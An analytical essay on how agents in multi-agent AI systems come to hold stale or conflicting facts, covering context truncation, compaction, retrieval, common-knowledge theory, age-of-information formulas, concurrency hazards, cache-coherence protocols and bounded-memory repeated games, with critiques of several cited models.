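# Stale and overlong context in systems of interacting AI agents

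## How two agents come to hold different versions of a fact

AI agents work together mostly by exchanging text. Each agent acts on the text in its current context, and two agents in the same exchange seldom have the same text. One may still have an instruction that another lost fifty messages ago, or a figure that somebody has since corrected. Engineers call such a figure stale. Letting every agent keep everything would address these differences, but language models use very long texts less reliably than short ones. Researchers have studied both problems with formal models, controlled experiments and observations of working systems.

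### What an agent has to go on

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and writes a continuation. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". At each turn of the loop, software sends the model a text, and the model writes either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as one that reads a file or queries a database. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, appends the result to the text and sends the whole text back. The model retains nothing of the task between calls, so anything that is to affect its next step must be in that text.

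The text has a maximum length, the context window, which developers measure in tokens (word pieces). According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the limit covers everything in the request, including standing instructions, every message so far, tool results, images, documents and tool definitions, as well as the output the model is writing. Tool results can take up nearly all of it. In *Context engineering* (2026), a tutorial for Anthropic's customers, Isabella He had an agent read eight synthetic review articles on ageing research, each about 41,000 tokens long. By the end, the context held 335,279 tokens, of which file contents made up 96.3%, the agent's own reasoning 1.7%, and the user's task description 0.1%. This was a single run on deliberately long documents, and an agent that mostly exchanges short messages would have a very different mix.

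OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists one million tokens for each of its four latest models and 200,000 for several older ones that are still available. If a system pairs a new model with an older, cheaper one, one agent's window can therefore be five times as large as the other's.

Some of the text may be older than the task. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, starts each session by loading notes that it wrote in earlier sessions. It loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first. The remaining notes stay on disk and don't affect the model unless something loads them.

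A tool result shows the state of something when the tool ran. If an agent reads a file at step 3 and another agent edits it at step 5, the first agent's context still contains the old text. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) gives an example from an online shop. An agent read a configuration file that set the free-shipping threshold at 100. The threshold was then changed to 50 without the agent seeing the change, and the agent answered that an order of 60 did not qualify. Messages between agents can become outdated in the same way, because each contains the information the sender had when writing it.

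Liu and colleagues also give a definition. They write the context of agent $A$ before step $t$ as the prompt $p$ followed by the actions and observations so far, $C_A^t = (p, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$. If action $a_i$ reads a resource $R$, the observation is $o_i = \mathrm{read}_i(R)$. Then

$$\mathrm{stale}(o_i, j) \iff o_i \in C_A^j \ \text{ and } \ o_i \neq \mathrm{read}_j(R).$$

An observation is stale at step $j$ if it is still in the context but differs from what the same source would return if read at step $j$. An outdated result that the software has already removed from the context is a different problem. Age alone does not make a result stale. A copy of a file still matches after a thousand steps if nobody has changed the file, while a copy of a share price may be out of date after ten seconds. A copy that matches its source counts as fresh even if the source is wrong.

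The definition covers tool results. To apply it to a message or a summary, we have to treat the statement as a copy of something the agent could look up or ask about again. That seems reasonable for a deadline or a price, but it is harder for a plan that rests on several observations. Liu and colleagues' own repair software does not correct summaries, plans or decisions.

### What software does with a full or ageing context

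Every agent has an update policy, a set of rules for refreshing, cutting, summarising and refilling its context. The common rules fall into four types, and each type affects a changing fact differently.

Truncation removes part of the context, usually the oldest part, and leaves the rest word for word, often with no sign that anything is missing. Anthropic says that chat interfaces such as claude.ai can drop the oldest content first, while its API rejects an input that is too long and leaves the developer to shorten it. Two posts on OpenAI's developer forum quote the reference page for the same truncation setting differently. In the wording quoted in *Conversations API*, the software drops items from the beginning of the conversation, while in *Documentation issues* it drops them from the middle. Both quotations are second-hand and may come from different dates, but two agents with contexts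 of the same length can end up with quite different facts if one context was cut from the beginning and the other from the middle.

A more selective cut removes only old tool results. The software replaces each one with a short placeholder, so the model still has a record of the call. In the tutorial's ageing-research task, this roughly halved the peak, to 173,137 tokens. Isabella He calls the method lossless because the agent can call the tool again, but that is true only while the source stays the same. If a file has changed, a second read returns the new text. This is useful for checking a deadline, but it doesn't help an agent that needs to know what the file contained before the edit.

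Compaction replaces earlier context with a summary, usually written by the model itself. In the same tutorial, the software summarized the context when it passed 180,000 tokens. The summary was about 2,783 tokens long, and the next call carried 5,635 tokens. Isabella He then searched the summary for three facts central to the task and three obscure figures from appendix tables, and found only the three central facts. The check is crude, because it searched a single summary for strings such as "18" and "60", but the result fits Anthropic's general warning that aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance appears only later. After the summary, the agent ran two searches and wrote its final answer without reopening any of the eight documents.

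For a fact that changes, the trouble with a summary is its date. It records the state of things when the model wrote it, in a form that looks like settled knowledge, and it outlasts the messages that would show how old the information is. Checking one may not be possible. The compaction item that OpenAI's software passes from one stretch of a conversation to the next is, as OpenAI's *Compaction* describes it, opaque and not meant for people to read, so a developer cannot open it to see which deadline it contains. (A worker agent that hands a short summary of its findings to a lead agent performs a similar compression across two contexts.)

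Retrieval keeps information in a store outside the context window, such as a database or a folder of notes, and brings back pieces when the agent asks for them or a search identifies them as relevant. The store can hold far more than the window and lasts from one session to the next, but storing a fact does not keep it up to date. In the tutorial, a second session read the notes that a first session had taken on four of the eight articles, then opened only the other four. It finished with a context of 172,623 tokens, against 333,977 for a session with no notes. It used fewer tokens because it did not reopen the first four articles, so if someone had revised one of them in the meantime, the agent would have written its synthesis from the old version.

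Yu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective*, distinguish a memory pool that all agents share from separate stores that agents synchronise selectively. They argue that agents sharing a pool without coordination overwrite each other's entries and read stale or inconsistent versions, and that separate stores diverge unless somebody manages them. This is a position paper, with no measurements of how often either problem occurs.

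Re-reading the source is the only one of the four that brings in the current value. The agent keeps a pointer, such as a file path, a saved query or a web link, and loads the content when it needs it. Anthropic describes Claude Code as working partly this way, searching the live file system, which is slower but avoids relying on an index that may be out of date. Re-reading helps only if the source still exists and the agent has some reason to look. It also leaves two versions in the context unless the software removes the old copy. Liu and colleagues tested software that repairs or removes the old copy when a file changes.

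### One deadline, four agents

Suppose several agents exchange 60 messages about a piece of work. Message 8 sets a deadline of Friday, message 30 moves it to Wednesday, and no other message mentions the date. Four of the agents received all 60 messages but manage their contexts differently. After message 60, their states are as follows.

| Agent | What its software keeps | Deadline in its context | Condition |
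|---|---|---|---|
| A | the last 15 messages (46–60) | none | missing |
| B | the last 40 messages (21–60) | Wednesday | current |
| C | the last 55 messages (6–60) | Friday and Wednesday | conflicting |
| D | a summary of messages 1–20, and the last 15 messages | Friday | stale |

Agent D's software wrote a summary at message 20 and never revised it. Message 30 came after the summary was written and has since dropped out of the recent messages.

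The four conditions call for different repairs. Agent A lacks the fact, and a well-built agent can ask or look it up, though it may also guess. Agent C has everything it needs, because the order of the messages shows which date came later, but the model has to find and connect two short statements 22 messages apart in a long text. By the strict definition, C's context does contain a stale statement, in message 8, but unlike D's, it also contains the correction. Agent D's problem is the hardest to detect from within, because nothing in its context marks Friday as doubtful. Liu and colleagues observe that existing agent software does little to notify a model when a fact it has read goes out of date.

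Agents A, B and C all keep the newest $k$ messages and differ only in $k$. After message 60, an agent has no deadline in its context if $k$ is below 31, only the corrected date if $k$ is from 31 to 52, and two conflicting dates if $k$ is 53 or more. No value of $k$ keeps the original date, Friday, without the correction, because any run of the newest messages that includes message 8 also includes message 30. The date an agent holds also depends on how far the exchange has gone. Agent B has the corrected date at message 60 and loses it at message 70, while Agent A had it from message 30 to message 44.

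Agents A and D, by contrast, see the same 15 recent messages but have different update policies. Keeping more recent messages would only partly help D. With 31, it would have Wednesday from message 30 but still have Friday from the summary, leaving it with both dates, like C. To remove the old date, D's software would have to rewrite the summary or check the deadline at its source. Other policies can produce D's condition without a summary. For example, if an agent can keep 15 messages and its software cuts from the middle, leaving the first ten and the last five, the agent has Friday but not the correction.

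Agents could easily come to hold different versions of a fact in the design that Yuen, Gomez Medina and colleagues (2025) describe in *Intrinsic Memory Agents*. Each agent's context contains the opening task description, the agent's own memory, and the most recent turns, added from the latest backwards until one doesn't fit. A deadline in the task description would therefore stay in every agent's context, even after a later correction had dropped out. The correction might not reach an agent's memory either. After an agent speaks, a model updates that agent's memory using only the old memory and the agent's latest output, so a correction from another agent is saved only if the first agent includes it in what it writes. Yuen and colleagues want the memories to differ so that each agent keeps its specialism, and they accept that the agents increasingly diverge in how they interpret the context.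 That may well be useful for design opinions, but a deadline should be the same for every agent.

The advertised size of a context window is therefore a poor guide to what an agent has in it. Two agents running on the same million-token model can hold different facts because one developer left compaction at the tutorial's default trigger of 150,000 tokens and another switched it off. Developers can also replace the instructions for writing the summary. If one agent's instructions focus on code and variable names, its summary may drop a date that another agent's summary keeps.

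The example has so far assumed that nobody repeats the old date. Suppose agent D now writes message 61, reminding the others that the work is due on Friday. Agent A, which had no deadline, now has a stale one. Agent B, which had only the correct date, now has two conflicting dates, as does C. The most recent date is wrong for both of them, so a rule of trusting the latest message, which would have given C the correct date at message 60, now fails.

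## Formal models of consistency between agents and of its cost

After agent D's mistaken reminder, the four agents might try to settle the deadline by confirming it to one another. Computer scientists studied how far this can work in networks of machines decades before language models existed, and most of the formal work on agents borrows from that research.

### What agents can know about one another

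Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, distinguish several levels at which a group can have a fact. Write $K_i\varphi$ for "agent $i$ knows $\varphi$", where only true statements count as known. If every agent in the group knows $\varphi$, then $E\varphi$ holds. If everyone also knows that everyone knows it, $E^2\varphi$ holds, and so on upwards. The fact is common knowledge if all the levels hold at once:

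$$C\varphi \equiv E\varphi \wedge E^2\varphi \wedge E^3\varphi \wedge \cdots$$

The higher levels matter when agents have to act together. Agents A and B may both know that the deadline is Wednesday, but if A doesn't know that B knows, A can't count on B's part being ready.

Jim Gray's coordinated attack problem of 1978 shows why messages may never give a group common knowledge. Two generals in separate camps win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A sends a proposal to attack at dawn. It arrives, but A doesn't know that, so A won't attack until B confirms. B confirms, but doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, and knows that A won't attack without it. If A confirms the confirmation, A doesn't know whether that message arrived either, and so on.

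The proof starts by assuming that some procedure lets the generals attack after $k+1$ messages have been delivered. Whoever sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it got through. Since the two always attack together, the other general must attack even if that message is lost, so $k$ messages would have been enough. Repeating the argument removes every message, but with no messages B has no reason to attack, so no such procedure exists. According to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026), this was the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable.

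Halpern and Moses turn the puzzle into a general theorem. They show that a guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge of the attack, and that if messages can always fail to arrive, a fact is common knowledge at a given time only if it would also have been common knowledge had no message arrived. Agents may therefore have common knowledge of something built into all of them from the start, or of the time on a clock they can all see, but not of a change of deadline that reaches them by message.

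The same result holds if every message eventually arrives but there is no limit on the delay. If each message instead takes either no time or exactly $\epsilon$ seconds, and nobody can tell which, each further step of "A knows that B knows" takes another $\epsilon$ seconds. Common knowledge needs infinitely many such steps, so it is never reached. But if every message took exactly $\epsilon$ seconds, a single message would create common knowledge after $\epsilon$ seconds. So would a message marked with the time on a clock that both agents can read. The obstacle is uncertainty about timing, so a slow channel with a fixed delay is better for reaching common knowledge than a fast one with a variable delay.

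Networks work anyway, because most tasks don't need common knowledge. Halpern and Moses define weaker states in which all agents come to know a fact within $\epsilon$ seconds of one another, or eventually, or by a given reading on their own clocks, such as the end of a phase of work. When a deadline changes, it is normally enough for every agent to have the new date before the next phase begins. Even these weaker states aren't always attainable, though. Over a channel that can lose any message, the generals can make it very likely, but can't guarantee, that if one attacks the other will eventually follow.

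Unlike the generals, agents with limited contexts forget messages. Halpern and Moses let an agent's knowledge depend on any function of what it has observed, including functions that lose information, so their impossibility theorem covers processors that forget. They were not writing about language models, so treating a model's context as such a function is an inference from their definitions. If we accept it, forgetting adds another difficulty, because a confirmation shows that an agent received a message but not that the agent still has it. If agent B had answered the correction in message 30 with "noted", the other agents would have had good reason to think B knew the new date. They would have been wrong from message 70 on, because B's software had dropped message 30. Common knowledge based on shared starting instructions could disappear in the same way if one agent's software cut or rewrote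 them.

The theory leaves out false beliefs and overload, both of which matter here. Agent D believes that the deadline is Friday, but this is false, so it doesn't count as knowledge. The theorem doesn't cover how often agents hold such beliefs or how long they keep them. The theory leaves out overload because it treats an agent as knowing everything that follows from what it has in view, however hard that is to work out. Agent C therefore counts as knowing the correct date as soon as both messages are in its context, even if the model overlooks one of them.

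### How old an agent's information is

The age of information, which Kaul, Yates and Gruteser analysed in *Real-Time Status* (2012), is a common measure of how out of date a receiver's information is. It is the time since the source produced the newest update that the receiver has. The age grows by one second every second and drops when a newer update arrives.

Kaul and colleagues took a source that sends updates at random moments, at an average rate $\lambda$, to a receiver that handles them one at a time in order of arrival. Handling an update takes a random time with average $1/\mu$. The load $r = \lambda/\mu$ is the fraction of the time for which the receiver is busy. The average age is then

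$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\mu}\left(1 + \frac{1}{r} + \frac{r^2}{1-r}\right).$$

The formula comes from the area under the saw-toothed graph of age against time. Let $X$ be the gap between one update and the next, and $T$ the time from when the later update is sent until the receiver has finished handling it. The average age is $\lambda\,(E[X^2]/2 + E[XT])$. When gaps and handling times are both exponentially distributed, $E[X^2]/2$ is $1/\lambda^2$ and $E[XT]$ is $1/(\lambda\mu) + \lambda/(\mu^2(\mu-\lambda))$. Multiplying their sum by $\lambda$ gives the three terms above, which represent the time to handle an update, the gap between updates, and an effect of waiting in the queue.

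| Load $r$ | Handling | Gaps between updates | Queueing | Average age, in handling times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 5.00 | 0.05 | 6.1 |
| 0.53 | 1 | 1.89 | 0.60 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.11 | 8.10 | 10.2 |

The average age of an agent's information is lowest at a load of about 0.53. For an agent that needs 30 seconds per message, this means an update roughly every 57 seconds and an average age of 105 seconds. If updates come every 150 seconds, the average age rises to about three minutes because the agent is usually waiting for the next one. Updates that come too often can also leave the agent out of date. If they come every 33 seconds, the average age rises to about five minutes because messages queue before the agent can process them.

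A queue is a fair description of a context window when the software gives an agent one message per call, in order. If the software instead adds all the waiting messages to the context before the next call, the newest one doesn't have to wait behind the others, so waiting no longer explains the steep rise at high load. Heavy traffic may still do harm because the model can miss the newest message among many or use an older one, but the formula does not cover this mechanism. Unlike a queue, where a newer update replaces an older one, a context keeps both at least until the software cuts something, and the formula has no term for cutting or summarising.

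The formula suits quantities that change constantly, such as a position or a price, better than facts that change once, because age alone doesn't make a statement stale.

### A formula for consistency with limited memory

*Modeling Response Consistency in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Helmi, 2025) presents a model designed for language-model agents with limited memory. It compares one agent that handles several topics in a shared context with several agents that handle one topic each. Correct and wrong statements about each topic arrive at random, and an agent keeps each statement for a time $M$. The model's output is the Response Consistency Index, a score between 0 and 1.

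For two topics with the same total rate of statements $\lambda$, a wrong share $q$ and no correlation between the topics, the formulas reduce to

$$\mathrm{RCI}_{\text{shared}} = \left(1-e^{-2\lambda M}\right)\left(1-q\,e^{-2\lambda M}\right),$$

$$\mathrm{RCI}_{\text{separate}} = \left[\left(1-e^{-\lambda M}\right)\left(1-q\,e^{-\lambda M}\right)\right]^2.$$

When $\lambda = 1$, $M = 2$ and half of the statements are wrong, the shared context scores 0.973 and the two separate contexts score 0.650. Helmi concludes that a shared context handles noise better and makes better use of additional memory.

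These numbers are not a valid measure of consistency. When statements arrive at random at rate $\lambda$, $e^{-\lambda M}$ is the probability that none arrives during a period $M$. The main factor, $1-e^{-\lambda M}$, is therefore the probability that the memory contains at least one statement, true or false, and it rises with traffic. If twice as many statements arrive, with the same share of wrong ones, the shared score rises to 0.9995 and the separate score to 0.946. Helmi writes that a shared context overflows as the number of topics grows, but the model can't represent this overload, because every topic added to the formula raises the shared score.

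Helmi also labels $e^{-\lambda M}$ as the probability that a correct statement is still in memory. With $\lambda = 1$, this is 0.37 for $M = 1$, 0.14 for $M = 2$ and 0.02 for $M = 4$, so a longer memory would make an agent more likely to lose correct statements. The penalty for wrong statements uses the same term and is therefore very small. The shared context in the example still scores 0.964 if every statement is wrong.

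Two assumptions built into the model cause the gap between shared and separate contexts. The first is that $M$ is a length of time, so a shared context that receives twice as many statements also keeps twice as many, whereas real windows are limited in tokens. If each context kept the same number of statements, one separate agent would score exactly as much as the shared one. The second is that both separate agents must be right at the same time, while the shared agent must be right only once, which is why the second formula contains a square.

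Helmi tested no language models, and the paper's graphs plot its formulas. Facts in the model don't change, so nothing in it can become stale. A simpler part of the paper describes a real drawback of separate contexts, which is that agents need extra time to ask each other for information they lack. Helmi takes this time to be proportional to the number of agents. But the index itself gives no good reason to prefer one shared context.

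### Acting while others change things

The agents discussed so far only hold information, and the problem gets worse when they act on it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that many failures blamed on poor communication between agents are failures of concurrency control, the management of programs that read and change the same data at the same time.

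Their central observation is about time. A simple tool call takes milliseconds, while a model may reason for seconds or minutes between reading something and acting on it. Suppose that other agents change a certain file at random, once every ten minutes on average. The chance that it changes during a 50-millisecond database operation is about 0.008%. During two minutes of reasoning it is about 18%. (The rates are only an illustration, and Yang and colleagues give no figures of this kind.)

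They describe four hazards:

- **Stale read.** One agent reads a configuration file and writes a program that relies on the network addresses in it. Meanwhile another agent changes the addresses.
- **Lost update.** Two agents read the same version of a file and improve different functions in it. Each then saves the whole file, and the later save wipes out the earlier agent's work without either of them noticing.
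- **Stale correction.** One agent announces a plan to the group and a second sends a correction, but a third has begun to carry out the original plan before the correction reaches it.
- **Action-message mismatch.** In a shared world, such as the game Minecraft, an agent acts on a message about a situation that another agent's action has already undone.

Two agents with unlimited context windows and identical update policies could still run into all four problems, because the missing information either doesn't exist yet when an agent reads or hasn't reached the agent when it acts.

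Yu and colleagues complained that nobody had formally defined consistency for the memory of several agents. They split the problem into when one agent's changes become visible to the others and how an agent should reconcile conflicting versions when it reads them. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition from database theory called serializability. A run is correct if the final state and what each agent saw at every read match what could have happened if the agents had worked one after another in some order.

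Lyu and colleagues recorded a run that fails this test. A faulty update had left three services on a computer cluster with a bad version of their software. Agent A had to find and repair them, while agent B had to set up a trial copy of one service, using whatever version that service was running. A listed the services before the trial copy existed, and B read the version before A had repaired it. Both agents reported success, but the trial copy was left on the bad version. If the agents had run one after the other, the trial copy would have ended up on the repaired version, either because B copied that version or because A found the copy and repaired it too. The agents never wrote to the same object, so the common precaution of giving each agent its own objects to change would not have helped.

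Yang and colleagues answer several objections, including that better models will resolve conflicts themselves. They reply that as agents are added, some conflict becomes nearly certain however good the model is, and that negotiating in ordinary language takes extra inference and leaves nothing that engineers can debug. The arithmetic is right if conflicts are independent. With a 2% chance of conflict for each pair, five agents have an 18% chance of at least one conflict and twenty agents have a 98% chance. But a conflict doesn't necessarily lead to a failure. Lyu and colleagues' software tells an agent when something it read has been changed, and leaves the model to decide whether the change affects its plan. A cheap model misjudged this in only 5% of trials. Models can apparently resolve many conflicts once they are told about them, though this doesn't show that they can manage without being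 told.

Databases have two classic methods for keeping shared data consistent, and some hold that these already solve the problem for agents. With locking, a program reserves the data it uses and others wait. With optimistic control, programs go ahead freely, and one whose data has changed in the meantime starts again. Yang and colleagues reply that locks held during minutes of reasoning block everybody else, and that starting again throws the reasoning away. On ten tasks that Lyu and colleagues built to produce conflicts, agents with locks finished only 1.04 times as fast as agents working one after another, with 0.81 deadlocks (agents waiting for each other) per trial. Optimistic control was slower than working in turn, at 0.93 times the speed, and used 1.83 times the tokens. Agents with no coordination were fast but passed only 13% of trials. Lyu and colleagues report a speed of 1.4 times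 for their own method, with correctness within 5% of working in turn. However, they designed both the method and the tasks, and agents that seldom touch the same data would lose much less under either classic method.

A version of the optimistic approach with less overhead gives each agent its own copy of the files and merges the copies at the end. Yang and colleagues cite a programming experiment by Geng and Neubig in which agents with separate copies scored 63.3%, agents in one shared workspace 55.5%, and a single agent 57.2%. Agents with separate copies don't stay up to date with each other's changes, but their conflicts are postponed until the merge, when tests can detect them. This is practical for code but not for a live cluster or an email that has already been sent.

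The last objection is that copies need only agree eventually. Yang and colleagues answer that eventual agreement does not ensure correctness, because agents reason and act in the meantime. For example, all four agents might have Wednesday in their contexts by the evening, but one of them might have booked a Thursday delivery at noon.

I am convinced that the hazards exist, but much less convinced that they are frequent. Yang and colleagues took failure categories from other researchers' studies of agent traces and assigned concurrency causes to them. They limit the claim to agents that share data they can change, and leave measuring the trade-offs to later work.

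### When agents can do without coordination

Some tasks avoid these hazards. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5* (Meiklejohn, 2026) summarises Hellerstein and Alvaro's CALM theorem ("consistency as logical monotonicity"). The theorem states that a program has a consistent implementation without coordination if and only if it is monotonic, meaning that new information never invalidates its earlier conclusions.

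The question "Has anyone proposed Wednesday?" is monotonic because once the answer is yes, no later message can change it. Agents can therefore collect messages in any order and still end up agreeing. "Is Wednesday still the deadline?" is not monotonic, because a later message may turn a yes into a no. An agent can't be sure of its answer without checking that no such message is on its way.

Meiklejohn uses the theorem to explain why a shared notebook helped agents plan trips in an experiment by Ou and colleagues. The agents could only add entries, so they needed no locks. That fits the theorem but doesn't test it, because the experiment, as Meiklejohn describes it, had no comparison with a notebook that agents could edit. With an append-only notebook, every agent will eventually have the same entries, but if one entry gives Friday and another Wednesday, the agents still have to decide which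 is current. The theorem also assumes that agents keep what they receive. Software that cuts an agent's old messages in effect takes information back, even if nobody has retracted anything.

### The price of keeping copies current

If every agent based its knowledge on one common memory, Halpern and Moses's levels of knowledge would be equivalent, and anything one agent knew would be common knowledge. A shared folder doesn't quite achieve this for language-model agents, because each agent acts on the copy in its own context. The cores of a computer processor have the same problem. Each core keeps copies of data from the main memory in a small, fast store called a cache, and when one core changes the data, the other cores' copies become stale.

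The usual remedy is a cache coherence protocol. In the MESI protocol, each cached copy has one of four labels. A modified copy is the only valid cached copy and is newer than main memory. An exclusive copy is also the only valid cached copy, but it matches main memory. Shared copies are valid in several caches at once, and an invalid copy must not be used. When a core writes, the others receive a short notice that makes their copies invalid, and they fetch the new data only when they next need it. Sending a notice instead of the data saves a lot of traffic when a core rarely needs the new version, or when several writes occur between uses.

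*Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) applies this to agents that share documents. The baseline is software that sends every agent the full text of every document at every step. With five agents, 50 steps and one plan of 8,192 tokens, it sends 2,048,000 tokens, nearly all of which the agents have already received.

If $n$ agents use one document over $S$ steps with $W$ writes, resending it to every agent at every step takes $nS$ deliveries. With invalidation, each agent fetches the document once at the start and at most once more after each write, for a total of at most $n(1+W)$ fetches. Parakhin uses the looser bound $n(n+W)$, which also holds because $n$ is at least 1. Dividing $nS$ by this bound gives his theorem that invalidation cuts deliveries by a factor of at least $S/(n+W)$. The numbers for four agents and 40 steps are as follows.

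| | 2 writes | 20 writes |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries if software resends at every step | 160 | 160 |
| Most fetches with invalidation, $n(1+W)$ | 12 | 84 |
| Saving guaranteed by that count | 92.5% | 47.5% |
| Saving guaranteed by Parakhin's formula | 85% | 40% |
| Saving in Parakhin's simulation | 95.0% | 84.2% |
| Saving from fetching at each use, with no stored copies | about 75% | about 75% |

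Parakhin's simulation had four agents, three documents of 4,096 tokens each and 40 steps, with ten runs for each setting. At every step, each agent acted with a probability of 0.75 and picked a document at random to read or write. The simulation used no language model. A program counted the tokens that would have been transferred, so the savings don't show whether agents would do their work as well or better.

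I calculated the bottom row from these settings. Four agents acting three-quarters of the time over 40 steps perform about 120 actions, or 40 per document. If they fetched the document every time they used it, without storing a copy, there would be 40 fetches instead of 160 deliveries, a saving of 75%. Most of the saving therefore comes from not sending agents documents they aren't using. Invalidation raises it to 95.0% with few writes and 84.2% with many. The same count explains why the simulation still showed an 81% saving at 36 writes, which surprised Parakhin because his formula does not guarantee any saving at that point. Agents that use a document about 40 times don't need to fetch it much more often than that, however often it changes.

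The theorem applies only if agents fetch documents on demand. Parakhin concedes that if the software puts every document into every prompt, invalidation saves nothing. He argues that modern systems have largely stopped doing this, and instead give the model a file name or a search tool and let it retrieve the text. That may well be true, but such systems have already made the largest saving in the table. In his test of agents that hold only references and fetch the text when they need it, the method he recommends by default, which sends notices only once a write is complete, used 341,036 tokens. Sending them as soon as a write begins used 16,798. Parakhin advises against the default method for such agents, which is hard to reconcile with his argument that fetching on demand makes it worthwhile.

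His accounting also treats a stored copy as free to use. That is nearly true for a processor, but a language model needs the document in the text of every call that uses it. Invalidation only avoids fetching the document again. The tokens of a copy that stays in the context still count as input on each call, though providers often charge less for repeated text.

Besides the savings, Parakhin claims that no agent works from an outdated copy for more than a set number of steps. He checked this with software that explores every state a small model can reach, and it found no violations for three agents, one document and a limit of three steps. But the specification he prints lets an agent read a valid copy any number of times, and by its own formula five reads in a row break the limit, so the printed version doesn't establish the limit. In a sounder check, he removed the notices, and the software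 found a sequence of steps after which two agents each held what they took to be the only valid copy.

When a core fetches new data, it overwrites the invalid copy in its cache, but an agent's context keeps the old version alongside the new one unless software such as Liu and colleagues' Concord deals with it.

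## Formal results on players with memories of different length

Game theorists have studied two players who repeat the same game many times and remember different numbers of past rounds. This is a simplified version of an agent that keeps 40 messages interacting with one that keeps 15. In one broad setting, the longer memory gives no advantage.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so in a single game two self-interested players both defect and get 1 each.

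Repetition changes this because players can respond to earlier moves. Suppose X plays grim trigger, which means X cooperates until Y defects and then defects in every later round. If the game continues after each round with probability $\delta$, Y expects $3/(1-\delta)$ from always cooperating and $5+\delta/(1-\delta)$ from always defecting. Always cooperating is at least as good for Y when $\delta$ is at least one half. The folk theorem, which Roemheld (2013) explains in *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief*, generalises this by showing that such threats can sustain a wide range of average payoffs if the game is likely enough to continue. Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian (2011) proved a version for players with bounded memories in *The Bounded Memory Folk Theorem*, so limited memory doesn't in itself rule out cooperation.

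A memory-$k$ strategy (for a language model, $k$ is the history length) gives a probability of cooperating for each possible record of the last $k$ rounds. Each round has four possible outcomes, so a memory-one strategy consists of four probabilities. Tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, is a memory-one strategy. Tit for two tats is a memory-two strategy because it defects only if the other player defected in both of the last two rounds. A memory-five strategy has 1,024 probabilities and a memory-ten strategy has more than a million, which suggests that the player with the longer memory should do better.

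### Averaging away the extra memory

Suppose player X has a fixed strategy that uses only the recent history $h$, while player Y also uses some older history $g$. Press and Dyson (2012) proved in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that Y has another strategy, using only $h$, that gives both players the same long-run average payoffs as the original one.

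The proof starts from the fact that the players choose independently and X ignores $g$. After any full history, the probability that X plays $x$ and Y plays $y$ is therefore

$$P(x,y\mid h,g)=P(x\mid h)\,P(y\mid h,g).$$

The same recent history can follow many different older ones. Weighting each $g$ by how often it accompanies $h$ gives Y's averaged strategy,

$$\bar q(y\mid h)=\sum_g P(y\mid h,g)\,P(g\mid h).$$

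Averaging the first equation in the same way gives $P(x,y\mid h)=P(x\mid h)\,\bar q(y\mid h)$. So after each recent history, the four outcomes are as likely as they would be if Y had always used $\bar q$.

It remains to show that each recent history would still occur equally often after the replacement. Press and Dyson leave this step implicit, but an argument from a later appendix of their paper supplies it. Let $v(h)$ be the long-run share of rounds that follow recent history $h$. Each round produces a new recent history $h'$ by adding the latest outcome and dropping the oldest, so

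$$v(h')=\sum_h v(h)\,P(h\to h').$$

The probabilities $P(h\to h')$ depend only on X's strategy and $\bar q$. The shares from the original game therefore also describe a steady state of the game with the shorter memory, and the average payoffs are the same.

There may, however, be more than one steady state, a problem readers discussed in the comments on Shulman (2012), *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Two tit-for-tat players each get 3 in every round if both begin by cooperating, but only 1 if both begin by defecting. The replacement must then also start with moves that lead to the same steady state. If every move has some chance of being either cooperation or defection, there is only one steady state.

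In a small example, X chooses each move by tossing a fair coin, and Y plays tit for two tats. X defects twice in a row a quarter of the time, so Y cooperates in 75% of rounds. The memory-one replacement for Y is as follows.

| Last round | Share of rounds | Y's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 37.5% | 1 |
| Only X cooperated | 12.5% | 1 |
| Only Y cooperated | 37.5% | 2/3 |
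| Both defected | 12.5% | 0 |

The 2/3 follows from Y's own last move. Because Y cooperated, X can't have defected in both of the two rounds before that move. Three equally likely pairs of moves remain, and in two of them X cooperated in the later round, so tit for two tats would cooperate despite X's latest defection. The replacement cooperates with probability $0.375+0.125+0.375\times 2/3=0.75$, as before. With either strategy, X averages 3.125 per round and Y averages 1.875.

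The sequence of moves is different, though, because tit for two tats never punishes an isolated defection and the replacement sometimes does. X would need to remember more than one round to notice the difference.

### A short memory that controls the score

The theorem allowed Press and Dyson to look for strong memory-one strategies without worrying about opponents with longer memories. In one of their examples, X cooperates with probability 11/13 if both players have just cooperated, 1/2 if only X did, 7/26 if only Y did, and 0 if neither did. Whatever Y does, X's long-run average payoff exceeds 1 by three times as much as Y's does. Y does best by always cooperating, which earns Y 1.91 per round and X 3.73.

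Press and Dyson derive such strategies from determinants, but a shorter argument also works. Count X as 1 in a round where X cooperates and 0 where X defects. Over a long game, the average change in this number from one round to the next must be zero. After the four outcomes, in the order just given, the expected changes are $-4/26$, $-13/26$, $7/26$ and $0$. In each case this equals

$$\tfrac{1}{26}\left[(\text{X's payoff}-1)-3\,(\text{Y's payoff}-1)\right].$$

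Since the changes average zero, the long-run average payoffs $s_X$ and $s_Y$ must satisfy $s_X-1=3(s_Y-1)$. Y's strategy and memory don't appear in the argument.

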